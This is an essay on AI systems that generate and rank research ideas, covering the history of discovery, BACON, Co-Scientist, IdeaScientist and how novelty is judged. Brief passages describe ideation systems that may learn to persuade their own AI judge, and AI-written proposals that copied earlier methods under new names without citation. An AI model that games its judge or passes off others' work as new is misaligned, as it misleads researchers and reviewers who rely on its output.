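# Automating Scientific Ideation, and Judging Research When Ideas Are Cheap

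## What a research idea is and how science has judged ideas

Automated scientific ideation is the use of computer programs, today mostly large language models, to propose what researchers might study. A research idea is a proposal that names a question, a conjecture or method that might answer it, and a way to test it, before anyone has run the test. "Fish oil is good for the circulation" is too vague to qualify because it doesn't specify whose circulation, compared with what, or which result would count against it. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, likewise requires a scientific hypothesis to be "a claim precise enough to be tested, challenged and potentially proven wrong". Ideation is producing such proposals, and execution is carrying them out by experiment, construction or proof.

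Until recently, people came up with nearly all scientific ideas, and the systems for judging those ideas (journals, referees, grant committees) developed around how quickly people could produce them.

### One idea from question to review

Raynaud's phenomenon is a disorder in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers clamp shut, so that the fingers turn white and numb. How to relieve it was an old question when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed in 1986 that fish oil in the diet might help. Swanson based the idea on published papers and ran no experiment. One group of medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily and arteries that constrict too readily. Another group reported that fish oil counteracts all three. Papers in one group rarely cited papers in the other, and Swanson found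 no published work that combined their results. Swanson used a computer to search databases for the articles, but made the connection without one. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to look for missing links of this kind.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a clinical trial that tested the idea. It randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the people examining them knew who took which. The investigators cooled the patients' hands in water baths, down to 10 °C, and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, cold no longer set off an attack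 in five of 11 who took fish oil, against one of nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another illness did not benefit. The idea therefore held for some patients but not others, and even the favourable result rests on a difference of four people. The investigators gave fish oil's effect on blood vessels as their reason for trying it, so the trial bears on Swanson's conjecture whether or not it owed anything to Swanson.

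The *American Journal of Medicine* published the write-up in February 1989. Journals normally put a paper through peer review before publishing it. An editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who look for mistakes, consider whether the result is new and important, and advise the editor to accept the paper, reject it or send it back for changes. Funding panels review proposals for work that nobody has done yet. Their members score and rank the proposals, and the agency pays for those at the top until the money runs out. Unlike a journal's reviewers, panel members have no results to examine, so they must guess from the idea how the work will turn out.

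Research seldom follows such a straight line. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide it into eight stages: idea generation, literature review, experiments, figures, writing, peer review, revision and publicity. They point out that a reviewer's objection can send researchers back to the experiments.

### Why philosophers left the source of ideas alone

For most of the twentieth century, philosophers of science wrote a great deal about testing ideas, as the fish-oil trial did, and almost nothing about finding them, as Swanson did in the library. William Whewell had already argued in 1840 that every discovery began with a "happy thought" for which no one could give rules. The terms that lasted come from Reichenbach (1938), who in *Experience and Prediction* distinguished how a thinker finds a theorem, the "context of discovery", from how the thinker defends it to the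 public, the "context of justification". Reichenbach observed that actual thinking is vague and skips steps, and left its study to psychology. The theory of knowledge, in his account, studies a "rational reconstruction" of that thinking, a chain of reasons that ought to lead from the starting point to the conclusion.

Karl Popper separated the origin of an idea from its testing more sharply in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, English translation 1959). He wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone, whether a tune or a theory, may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge, which begins once there is a statement to test.

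The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* reconstructs the reasoning behind this. On this view, the role of philosophy of science is to set norms for how scientists should proceed, and norms apply only to things a person can do correctly or incorrectly. If having an idea is a leap that follows no rule, philosophers have nothing to prescribe. People who reasoned this way also believed that an idea's merit does not depend on where it came from. Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, but this makes the structure neither better nor worse supported.

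That conviction seems sound, and it implies that an idea from a machine faces exactly the same tests as one from a person, though its holders had little reason to consider this. But Popper's tests apply to an idea that someone has already decided to test. They don't help a laboratory with fifty conjectures and money for two decide which two to test. Philosophers who returned to the subject from the 1970s on noticed this gap. Larry Laudan placed a "context of pursuit" between discovery and justification. Kenneth Schaffner, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, distinguished weak evaluation, which gives reasons to think a hypothesis promising, from strong evaluation, which gives reasons to think it true. Whether an idea deserves work now (its pursuit-worthiness) is therefore a separate question from whether it deserves belief. When ideas arrived slowly, scientists could decide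 what to pursue by experience and taste, without much theory.

### Simon's reply: discovery as search

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University and a founder of artificial intelligence, rejected the premise that discovery follows no rules. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argued that scientists use the same mental processes as chess players choosing a move or physicians making a diagnosis. They all solve problems by searching. A problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of permitted moves, which together define a "problem space" of every position the solver could reach. The space is usually far too large to search exhaustively, so the solver relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that favour some moves over others but don't guarantee a solution.

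Simon (1995), in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, added that scientists search several spaces at once: hypotheses, observations, instruments and ways of representing the problem. He explained the flash of insight as ordinary recognition. A person who knows a field well has expectations and notices when something violates them, as Fleming did when he saw that mould had destroyed the bacteria in a dish. Simon had some evidence that discovery needs no special gift. When experimenters gave fourteen college students Kepler's data on the planets without saying what the numbers were, four found Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun.

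Simon and his colleagues also built programs to do it. The best known are the BACON series, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) sets out their three core rules. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes that the quantity is always constant. For example, given six pairs of times and distances for a falling body, the program finds that distance rises with time, so it divides distance by time and gets a ratio that climbs from 0.98 to 5.89. This ratio also rises with time, so the program divides by time again, and all six values now lie between 9.75 and 9.83. It proposes that distance over time squared is constant, which is Galileo's law. BACON.3 used rules of this sort to arrive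 at versions of Kepler's third law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law, as Langley (1979) reported in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*.

It is debatable how much of the discovering the program did itself. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer examined its inputs. For Kepler's law, the first BACON received three imaginary planets at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 8 and 27, numbers which its builders admitted "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". A later version used figures for six real planets. The law of refraction relates the sines of two angles, and the programmers supplied the sines, which gave the program most of the answer. Heeffer also tried Ptolemy's refraction tables, which astronomers had for centuries, and found that a simple quadratic formula fits them perfectly, so a curve-fitting program given those tables would have found the wrong law.

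People had already chosen the question, picked out the relevant quantities and arranged them in columns before the search began. As Heeffer says, none of this refutes Simon's claim that idea-finding can be studied.

### Language models and the price of an idea

Language models remove much of that preparation. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece and adding it to the text. Because chance usually affects the choice, the same request can produce a different answer each time. Anyone can therefore ask for a research idea a thousand times and get a thousand replies, though the replies may not differ in substance.

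An agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop with tools. The model can output a command, such as one to search a database or run code. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the task is finished. An ideation agent generates, filters and ranks research ideas. BACON needed a table of numbers, but an agent can start from an English sentence such as "find two medical literatures that bear on each other and have never been connected".

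Kong and colleagues cite a system that produced complete research papers, including experiments, for about 15 dollars each, and the idea accounts for only part of that cost. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Terence Tao*, that "AI has driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", and compared the change to what the internet did to the cost of communication. On this view, the bottleneck has moved to evaluation. Science built peer review partly to keep out amateur theories of the universe, and scientists can argue about any single paper until they agree, which may take a few years. Tao's point was that this cannot work for a thousand papers a day. Cory-Wright similarly argues that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review will not speed up just because hypotheses arrive faster.

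Both are informed opinions, and neither comes with measurements. Even if ideas are cheap to generate, good ones can still be expensive to find. Suppose it costs *g* to generate an idea and *c* to test it, and a share *p* of ideas turn out to be worth having. If researchers test everything, each good idea costs them (*g* + *c*)/*p* on average. If *g* falls to zero, the cost is still *c*/*p*. With invented figures of $10,000 per test and one idea in a hundred worth having, each good idea costs at least a million dollars, however little it costs to generate ideas. Cheaper tests would lower that cost, as would a source of better ideas or a judge who could reject most of the bad ones before anyone paid to test them.

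Tao's examples from astronomy show why such a judge has a hard job. Kepler based his third law on six planets. Johann Bode later fitted a different rule, a kind of geometric progression, to the distances of the same six, and it also predicted a planet in the gap between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers then found Uranus where the rule put it, and Ceres in the gap. But Neptune was far from its predicted place, and the rule proved to be a numerical accident. Judged by fit alone, it had looked much like Kepler's law. A judge can also wrongly reject a good idea. Copernicus's Sun-centred system at first predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's did, so a referee who went by accuracy would have turned it down. Tao doubts that anyone can grade an achievement in isolation, because its worth depends partly on what later scientists make of it.

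Tao's remark raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether AI can supply ideas as good as those of researchers, or good enough to replace them. The second is how to judge ideas when there are far more of them than anyone can test. Answering one does not settle the other. A program that is wrong 999 times in a thousand may be an excellent source of ideas in a field where a computer can check each one in a minute, and close to useless where every check requires a clinical trial. But the first question also depends on the second, since anyone who reports that a machine's ideas are good has had to judge them somehow, usually before testing them.

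## How AI systems generate research ideas

Few of the ideas a language model generates are likely to be good, so most builders of ideation agents have the model generate far more than they need and add steps to find the best ones.

### A minimal pipeline: the Stanford agent

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a deliberately simple agent at Stanford University to compare with human researchers. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and only generates ideas for new ways of prompting language models, which means wording and sequencing the requests people send them. The agent takes a topic as input, such as prompting methods that make models state fewer falsehoods.

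The agent starts by searching the literature. Its model writes commands for Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to search for keywords, look up a particular paper or fetch a paper's reference list. The software keeps the top 20 papers from each command and stops the search at 120 papers. The model then scores every paper from 1 to 10 on whether it fits the topic, reports computational experiments and could inspire new projects.

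Next the model writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas on the topic. Each request includes six sample ideas, which the researchers wrote by summarising published papers, and the titles and abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from the best-scoring ones. It also includes the titles of all the ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat them.

The model repeats itself anyway, so the software removes near-duplicates. A second, much smaller model turns each idea into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. It drops any idea that scores above 0.8 against an earlier one, a threshold the researchers chose by reading sample pairs. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas remain.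 The agent expands these into full proposals, each with a problem statement, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

To build a ranker for the proposals, Si and colleagues used peer review as a stand-in for the quality of an idea. They collected 1,200 papers on language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, along with the reviewers' scores and the final decisions. Models did poorly when asked to predict a paper's score or decision directly, but better when asked to compare two papers. For the comparisons, the researchers rewrote the papers as proposals, randomly paired accepted papers with rejected ones, and asked models which of the two the conference had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Claude 3 Opus, 61.1% for GPT-4o and 50% expected by chance. The researchers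 used these papers only to choose the ranker's model, prompt format and number of rounds, not to train it.

The rounds follow the Swiss tournament format, which is common in chess. Each round pairs proposals with similar current scores, and the winner of each pair gets a point. Five rounds for 200 proposals take 500 comparisons, whereas comparing every proposal with every other would take 19,900. About half of the unbeaten proposals lose in each round, so roughly six finish with five points.

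When the researchers ran this tournament on the ICLR papers, the top ten had an average score of 6.42 from the conference's human reviewers, and the bottom ten averaged 4.69. This 1.73-point gap was the widest of the six settings they tried. The gap was 0.95 with four rounds and 1.30 with six. It varies so much between settings that it probably depends on which few papers happen to land in the top and bottom ten, and picking the best of six settings will have inflated the 1.73 figure.

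A bigger problem is that the ICLR papers described finished work. Even a paper rewritten as a proposal sets out a method its authors had already tried and adjusted. On untested ideas, the ranker agreed with expert reviewers only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Si, the first author, also picked the 49 best ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the ranker's 49. Reviewers still rated the agent's top-ranked ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, which suggests that the novelty came mostly from how the ideas were generated, not how they were ranked.

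### Co-Scientist: ideas that go round again

Google's Co-Scientist criticizes and revises its ideas many times, whereas the Stanford agent writes each idea once and judges it at the end. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) first described the system, and *Nature* published a fuller account in May 2026. A scientist types in a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns the goal into a list of requirements. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. A supervisor program then divides the work among six kinds of agent, which all run on the same model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions.

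The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. Sometimes it searches the web and builds on the papers it finds. It may also simulate a debate among several experts that ends with a refined hypothesis after several turns, or list intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true and assemble a hypothesis from them.

The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis quickly without looking anything up, discards the obviously flawed ones, and then reviews the rest with a full literature search. In a "deep verification" review, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions, splits those into smaller ones, and checks each separately. If one is false, the agent considers whether the hypothesis depends on it. The literature search made a large difference when Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, gave the agent already published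 ideas, which should score low for novelty. Their average novelty score was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can group them and remove duplicates. The Ranking agent runs a tournament among the hypotheses. The Evolution agent writes new versions of the leading ones by filling gaps in the reasoning, combining two hypotheses, simplifying one so that it is easier to test, or deliberately moving away from the current leaders. It never overwrites the original, so a bad revision can replace a good hypothesis only by beating it in the tournament.

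Finally, the Meta-review agent reads all the reviews and debates and summarises the recurring criticisms. The software adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round. In the developers' example, the system is searching for drugs against amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and such drugs must pass from the blood into the brain. If only 90% of reviews mention that a candidate cannot do so, the Reflection agent is instructed in the summary to check this every time. The underlying model does not change, and the system "learns" only through the text added to its instructions. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses.

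### The tournament and its arithmetic

The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. For top-ranked hypotheses, the model writes a debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, then picks a winner. The debate makes the choice depend less on the order of the two hypotheses. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single, shorter comparison. The agent prioritizes new and top-ranked hypotheses and tends to pair similar ones.

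The results feed into Elo ratings, which chess players have long used. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypothesis A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and hypothesis B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of A, which is roughly its chance of winning, is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

After the match, A's rating becomes *R*<sub>A</sub> + *K*(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>), where *S*<sub>A</sub> is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *K* is the most that one match can change a rating.

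Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is matched against one rated 1,400, and *K* is 32, a common value in chess. The 200-point difference gives an exponent of 0.5, and 10<sup>0.5</sup> is about 3.16, so the newcomer's expected score is 1/4.16, or 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, and rises to 1,224 while its opponent drops to 1,376. If it loses, it loses 32 × 0.24, about 8 points, so an upset moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result.

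### What a rising Elo shows when the system grades itself

Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings of hypotheses for 203 research goals, dividing those for each goal into ten equal batches from earliest to latest. Both the best rating in a batch and the average of its top ten rose over time, with no sign of levelling off.

Each match moves rating points from the losing hypothesis to the winner, so a rating only measures how a hypothesis fares against its rivals. Even if every hypothesis were poor, some would still climb well above 1,200. The rise shows that the model tended to pick later hypotheses over earlier ones. But the same model both writes and judges hypotheses, and the Meta-review agent keeps passing the judge's criticisms to the agents that write the hypotheses. Ratings would rise whether the hypotheses were improving or only getting better at persuading this judge. The 2025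 preprint warns that Elo may reward features that "do not necessarily align with scientists' preferences, quality, or accuracy".

Gottweis and colleagues tested the system's ratings against GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. They entered questions from its most difficult part as research goals, let the tournament rate the answers, and grouped the answers into bands 50 Elo points wide. Answers in the higher bands were more often correct. Those bands might have contained easier questions, so the team also had plain Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times to show how hard the questions in each band were. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

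This is evidence that the ratings track correctness on questions with settled answers. It is much weaker evidence for open research, where a hypothesis can be correct but not worth pursuing. Even on GPQA, the system's reviews were not especially accurate. In a separate test with a smaller Gemini model, Gottweis and colleagues found that the Reflection agent scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 65% of the time.

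Human experts also favored Co-Scientist less strongly than its own tournament did, which had put it well ahead of three ordinary models. Biomedical researchers who had set 11 of the goals ranked the output of all four systems without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but random ranking would give 2.5. All these figures were obtained with Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced, and a newer model might both write and judge better.

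In practice, people choose which of the tournament's top-ranked ideas to test. For a project on leukaemia drugs, oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five for the laboratory, where three made cancer cells less viable. That result is due partly to the ranking and partly to the oncologists' selection.

### What the systems of 2026 add

The Stanford agent and Co-Scientist both leave the model to work out how the papers they retrieve relate to one another. *Tree-of-Ideas* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has its system trace how a line of research developed before proposing anything. The system collects recent papers on a topic and follows their references back by up to three steps. For each pair in which one paper cites the other, the model records how the later paper improved on the earlier one, which shortcomings it addressed, and which it left or created. This produces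 a tree of research lines that lead up to one recent paper. The system then compares the branches, looking for a shortcoming that several share or a method in one that might solve a problem in another. It discards any proposal that rests on a single branch.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with diffusion models, which learn to generate data by adding noise to examples and then removing it. Starting from a 2025 paper, the system found two branches of research that had each improved the removal step but kept the same fixed, hand-designed procedure for adding noise. The system proposed learning that procedure from data instead. Someone who read only one branch could have thought the fixed procedure was specific to that branch.

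Three AI judges gave Tree-of-Ideas an average of 6.27 out of 10, well above the 5.36 of the next-best system. Five human researchers rated an older system, CoI-Agent, slightly higher than Tree-of-Ideas, at 6.71 against 6.62, though the AI judges had ranked CoI-Agent fourth of the six systems. That gap is too small to settle which system is better, but the human ratings don't support the large lead that the AI judges gave Tree-of-Ideas. The tests showing that each part of Tree-of-Ideas helps also relied on AI judges.

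Every branch in the tree leads to the same recent paper, so this method would probably have missed Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's phenomenon, which joined two literatures that rarely cited each other. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) look for such links. They observe that a problem in one field often resembles one that another field has already solved. Web search engines, for example, save time by quickly fetching a rough set of candidates and carefully ranking only those, and recommendation systems can do the same. The team, mostly at Meta and several universities, broke papers down into 2.77 million records, each giving a problem, the challenge it poses, the gap in earlier methods, the key intuition and the proposal.

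Three agents use this store. A gap finder identifies the shared limitation that keeps existing solutions in the field from meeting the challenge. An innovator searches other fields for mechanisms that have overcome a similar challenge and adapts one. A report writer produces the proposal, and must attach a database reference to the proposal's claims about earlier work and state what result would refute its predictions.

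Liu and colleagues also trained each agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. They used papers from 2026 as models of what to produce. The reward for an attempt is

*r* = 0.85 × *g* × (*r*<sub>free</sub> + *r*<sub>ref</sub> + *r*<sub>cit</sub>)/3 + 0.15 × *r*<sub>proc</sub>

The first term in the brackets is an AI judge's opinion of the work on its own. The second measures agreement with what the human authors did, and the third measures the overlap between the two lists of citations. The factor *g* is 0 if the attempt fails basic checks, such as those on its citations, and 1 otherwise. The term *r*<sub>proc</sub> covers how well the agent follows the rules on format and tools. The second and third terms thus reward the agent for doing what people went on to do, which discourages nonsense but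 may also discourage ideas that no person would have had.

The team gave the system the problem and challenge from each of 277 held-out papers and let it search only earlier literature. An AI judge scored its proposals at 74.6 out of 100 overall, against 60.6 for DeepScientist, the best rival using the same underlying model, Qwen3.6-27B. Most of this lead came from the division of labour and the search, since the untrained version already scored 73.5. Human annotators who compared proposals blind also favoured the trained system over most rivals, though its lead over DeepScientist was not statistically significant.

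The advantage was mainly in novelty, and its size depended on the measure. When the innovator searched other fields instead of its own, novelty relative to the proposal's own field rose from 36.3 to 67.0. That increase is nearly automatic, because a mechanism from another field will look unfamiliar in the proposal's own. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, in which a model generated its own solutions from closely related papers and the judge then scored how far the proposal differed from those solutions. On that measure, novelty rose only from 33.5 to 35.7.

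### Where the judge sits

All four systems generate and process many candidate ideas, and all use a language model to judge which ones to keep. They differ in how early the judging begins. The Stanford agent ranks only finished proposals, so a bad judge can discard good ideas but doesn't affect how the model writes them. In Tree-of-Ideas, the model reviews and refines each proposal before the final selection. In Co-Scientist, the judge's decisions determine which hypotheses the system develops further, and its criticisms go into the instructions for writing new ones. IdeaScientist uses an AI judge's scores in training, so the model that writes the ideas can learn the judge's biases. Someone who distrusts the Stanford agent's ranking can rank the 200 surviving ideas again, but IdeaScientist's developers would have to retrain its agents.

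## What makes an idea new, and new to whom

IdeaScientist's proposals scored much higher for novelty against work in their own field than against a model's solutions from closely related papers. Both scores can be right, because novelty is how far an idea differs from existing knowledge, and it is defined only once we specify whose knowledge or which literature, and as of what date.

### Distance from the closest earlier idea

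Let *K* be the body of knowledge to compare with, and let *d*(*i*, *k*) measure how much idea *i* differs from an item *k* in it. The novelty of *i* is its distance from the closest item:

*N*(*i*, *K*) = min<sub>*k* ∈ *K*</sub> *d*(*i*, *k*)

In 1986, the papers closest to Swanson's idea in the medical literature were about fish oil and blood, or about Raynaud's and blood. None proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil, so the idea was some distance from all of them. After Swanson published it, anyone who proposed it again had an idea at zero distance from the literature.

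Because *N* is a minimum, adding items to *K* can lower it but never raise it. Anyone who overlooks the closest earlier work will therefore overestimate an idea's novelty, and an incomplete search can never lead them to underestimate it.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes two choices of *K*. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every historically creative idea is also psychologically creative, but the reverse is not true. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the same comparison centuries earlier.

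Science mostly judges novelty by whether an idea is new to the published literature, a standard Boden does not list. Nobody can search every notebook, draft and conversation, so referees check only what is in print. An idea can pass that test even if another laboratory has known it for years without publishing it.

One can at least ask a person what they had read. Finding where an idea came from is much harder with a language model, because its training text is enormous and usually secret, and asking the model often won't reveal whether the idea came from that text.

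### Unfamiliar, surprising and valuable ideas

Boden defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. People who rate novelty easily confuse these qualities, and mistake unfamiliar ideas for new ones. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes a case that shows the differences. Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked Co-Scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. One of its suggestions was to block a class of enzymes that the approved cancer drug vorinostat blocks. This surprised Peltz, even though he was writing a grant application on the subject. A database search then found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned vorinostat and two had investigated it as a treatment. So the idea was surprising and unfamiliar to an expert, but not quite new to the literature. It was also valuable, at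 least in the laboratory. Vorinostat suppressed fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue, while drugs against two better-documented targets that Peltz chose for comparison did not.

Surprise depends on what someone expected. Boden describes three kinds. Someone can be surprised by an improbable event, such as an outsider winning the Derby, by an idea that fits a familiar way of thinking but that nobody had noticed, or by an idea that had seemed impossible. Many new ideas cause none of these, such as a proposal to repeat a well-known drug trial in a town where nobody has run it.

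Novelty without value is even easier to achieve. Treating Raynaud's with fish oil only on alternate Tuesdays is probably new to the world, but the schedule has no apparent value. Boden argues that the ideas in such a combination need an intelligible link, or they are like marbles shaken together in a bag. An ideation agent that maximises novelty alone would produce many combinations of unrelated ideas, and AI judges make this worse when they favour ideas that merely sound novel.

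### What experts miss, and what they find when they look

Most studies of AI-generated ideas ask experts to rate novelty. Experts can recognise a familiar method under unfamiliar wording, but they compare the idea only with the papers that come to mind, so they rate it as more novel when they forget similar papers.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts in language technology to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were copied and to find the sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the Stanford agent's code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on topics the experts knew well. Another four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and the last ten were sample papers from The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes whole research papers.

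The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one in one or two earlier papers step for step). A 4 meant that much of the method combined pieces of two or three earlier works. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

The source authors confirmed a score of 5 for seven of the 50 documents and a 4 for five more, a total of 12, or 24%. The total rises to 18, or 36%, if cases where the source authors could not be reached are included. The experts considered only two documents completely original. The published showpieces did worse than the fresh proposals, as five of the 14 showpieces had confirmed scores of 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36 proposals.

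One of those showpieces, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate the uncertainty of a language model's answers. Its method matched one in a 2023 paper part by part, but with the parts renamed. For instance, it called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs. Nobody had asked the reviewers in the Stanford study to look for such matches, and they had not noticed this one.

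The experiment has no human baseline, because the same experts did not also review 50 proposals by people with instructions to assume copying. It therefore cannot show that models copy more than researchers do. This matters most for the 4s, since much respectable research mixes methods from two or three earlier works. Researchers are supposed to cite those works, though, and these documents did not acknowledge their sources. The instructions may also have made the experts too suspicious, since the source authors lowered the score by two points or more in four cases. But experts with limited time will have missed some sources. I would put most weight on the seven confirmed 5s, which are hard to explain away and show that a proposal containing someone else's method can get past both software and reviewers. They do not show how often this happens with current models.

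### What software misses

Software can search far more papers than an expert can remember. The Stanford agent's last step is to search for papers that match each proposal. A model writes search queries until it has collected 100 papers or finished ten rounds. It then picks the ten most similar papers and compares the proposal with each. The agent discards any proposal that substantially matches one of them, which removes about 1% of proposals.

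To find out how much such checks miss, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when shown the original alongside, 51.3% when it had to search for the original, and 1.3% from memory alone. GPT-4o, which had written the copies, recognised 89.0%, 68.5% and 32.7%. The models could mostly tell that two methods were the same, and failed because they did not find the right paper. Their searches were half as long as the Stanford agent's, and the test contained only copies, so it does not measure false alarms.

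Comparing embeddings takes less work. The software treats an idea as new if no paper's embedding is close to the idea's. But embeddings reflect subject and wording as well as method, so renaming the parts of a copied method can move its embedding away from the source's. OpenScholar, a research tool that combines embeddings of 45 million papers with keyword and web search, suggested four or five related papers for each of the 12 documents with confirmed sources, but found the source for only one. Embeddings can also make a new idea look like an existing one. "Fish oil relieves Raynaud's" and "fish oil worsens Raynaud's" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close, but a laboratory that believed one would be very interested in evidence for the other.

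### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished result

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head holds its DNA, and it usually has a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and largely determines which species the phage can enter. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which produce their own heads but no tails. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had reached many species of bacteria, when a typical phage infects only one.

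They found by experiment that the tailless heads leave the cell and pick up tails from phages of different species, which carry them into new hosts. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their mechanism. Dolan says that Co-Scientist took days and that other leading models did not find the answer.

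Penadés's group had published part of the answer two years before. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) described cf-PICIs and their theft of tails. Co-Scientist had this paper, but it did not have the source of the tails. *New Scientist* reported in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* that the group had assumed cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages in the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked this assumption. Penadés told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

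The remaining step was short, but it had held up the people who knew the subject best. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* calls the use of tails from unrelated phages the "missing piece". The hypothesis differs from the 2023 paper mainly in whose tails the heads can use. That difference is large biologically but changes the wording little, so an embedding would probably place the two very close together.

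As far as anyone has shown, the hypothesis was new to the published literature, but it was not new to the world, because the London team already had the answer. The test used an unpublished result so that researchers could check the hypothesis at once and Co-Scientist could not have copied it from a paper. But a system can only succeed in such a test by proposing an idea that people have already had. This test also began with a question that the team knew was good.

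### An enzyme system and an unpublished thesis

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in phages. The agents studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

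Earlier studies had identified one family of reverse transcriptases, but Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude noticed a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units beside the enzyme's gene. Each unit is about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial repeats that gave rise to a gene-editing tool. When a phage with these repeats infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA, which suggests that they have a function. That function is unknown, and nobody has shown that the system edits genes.

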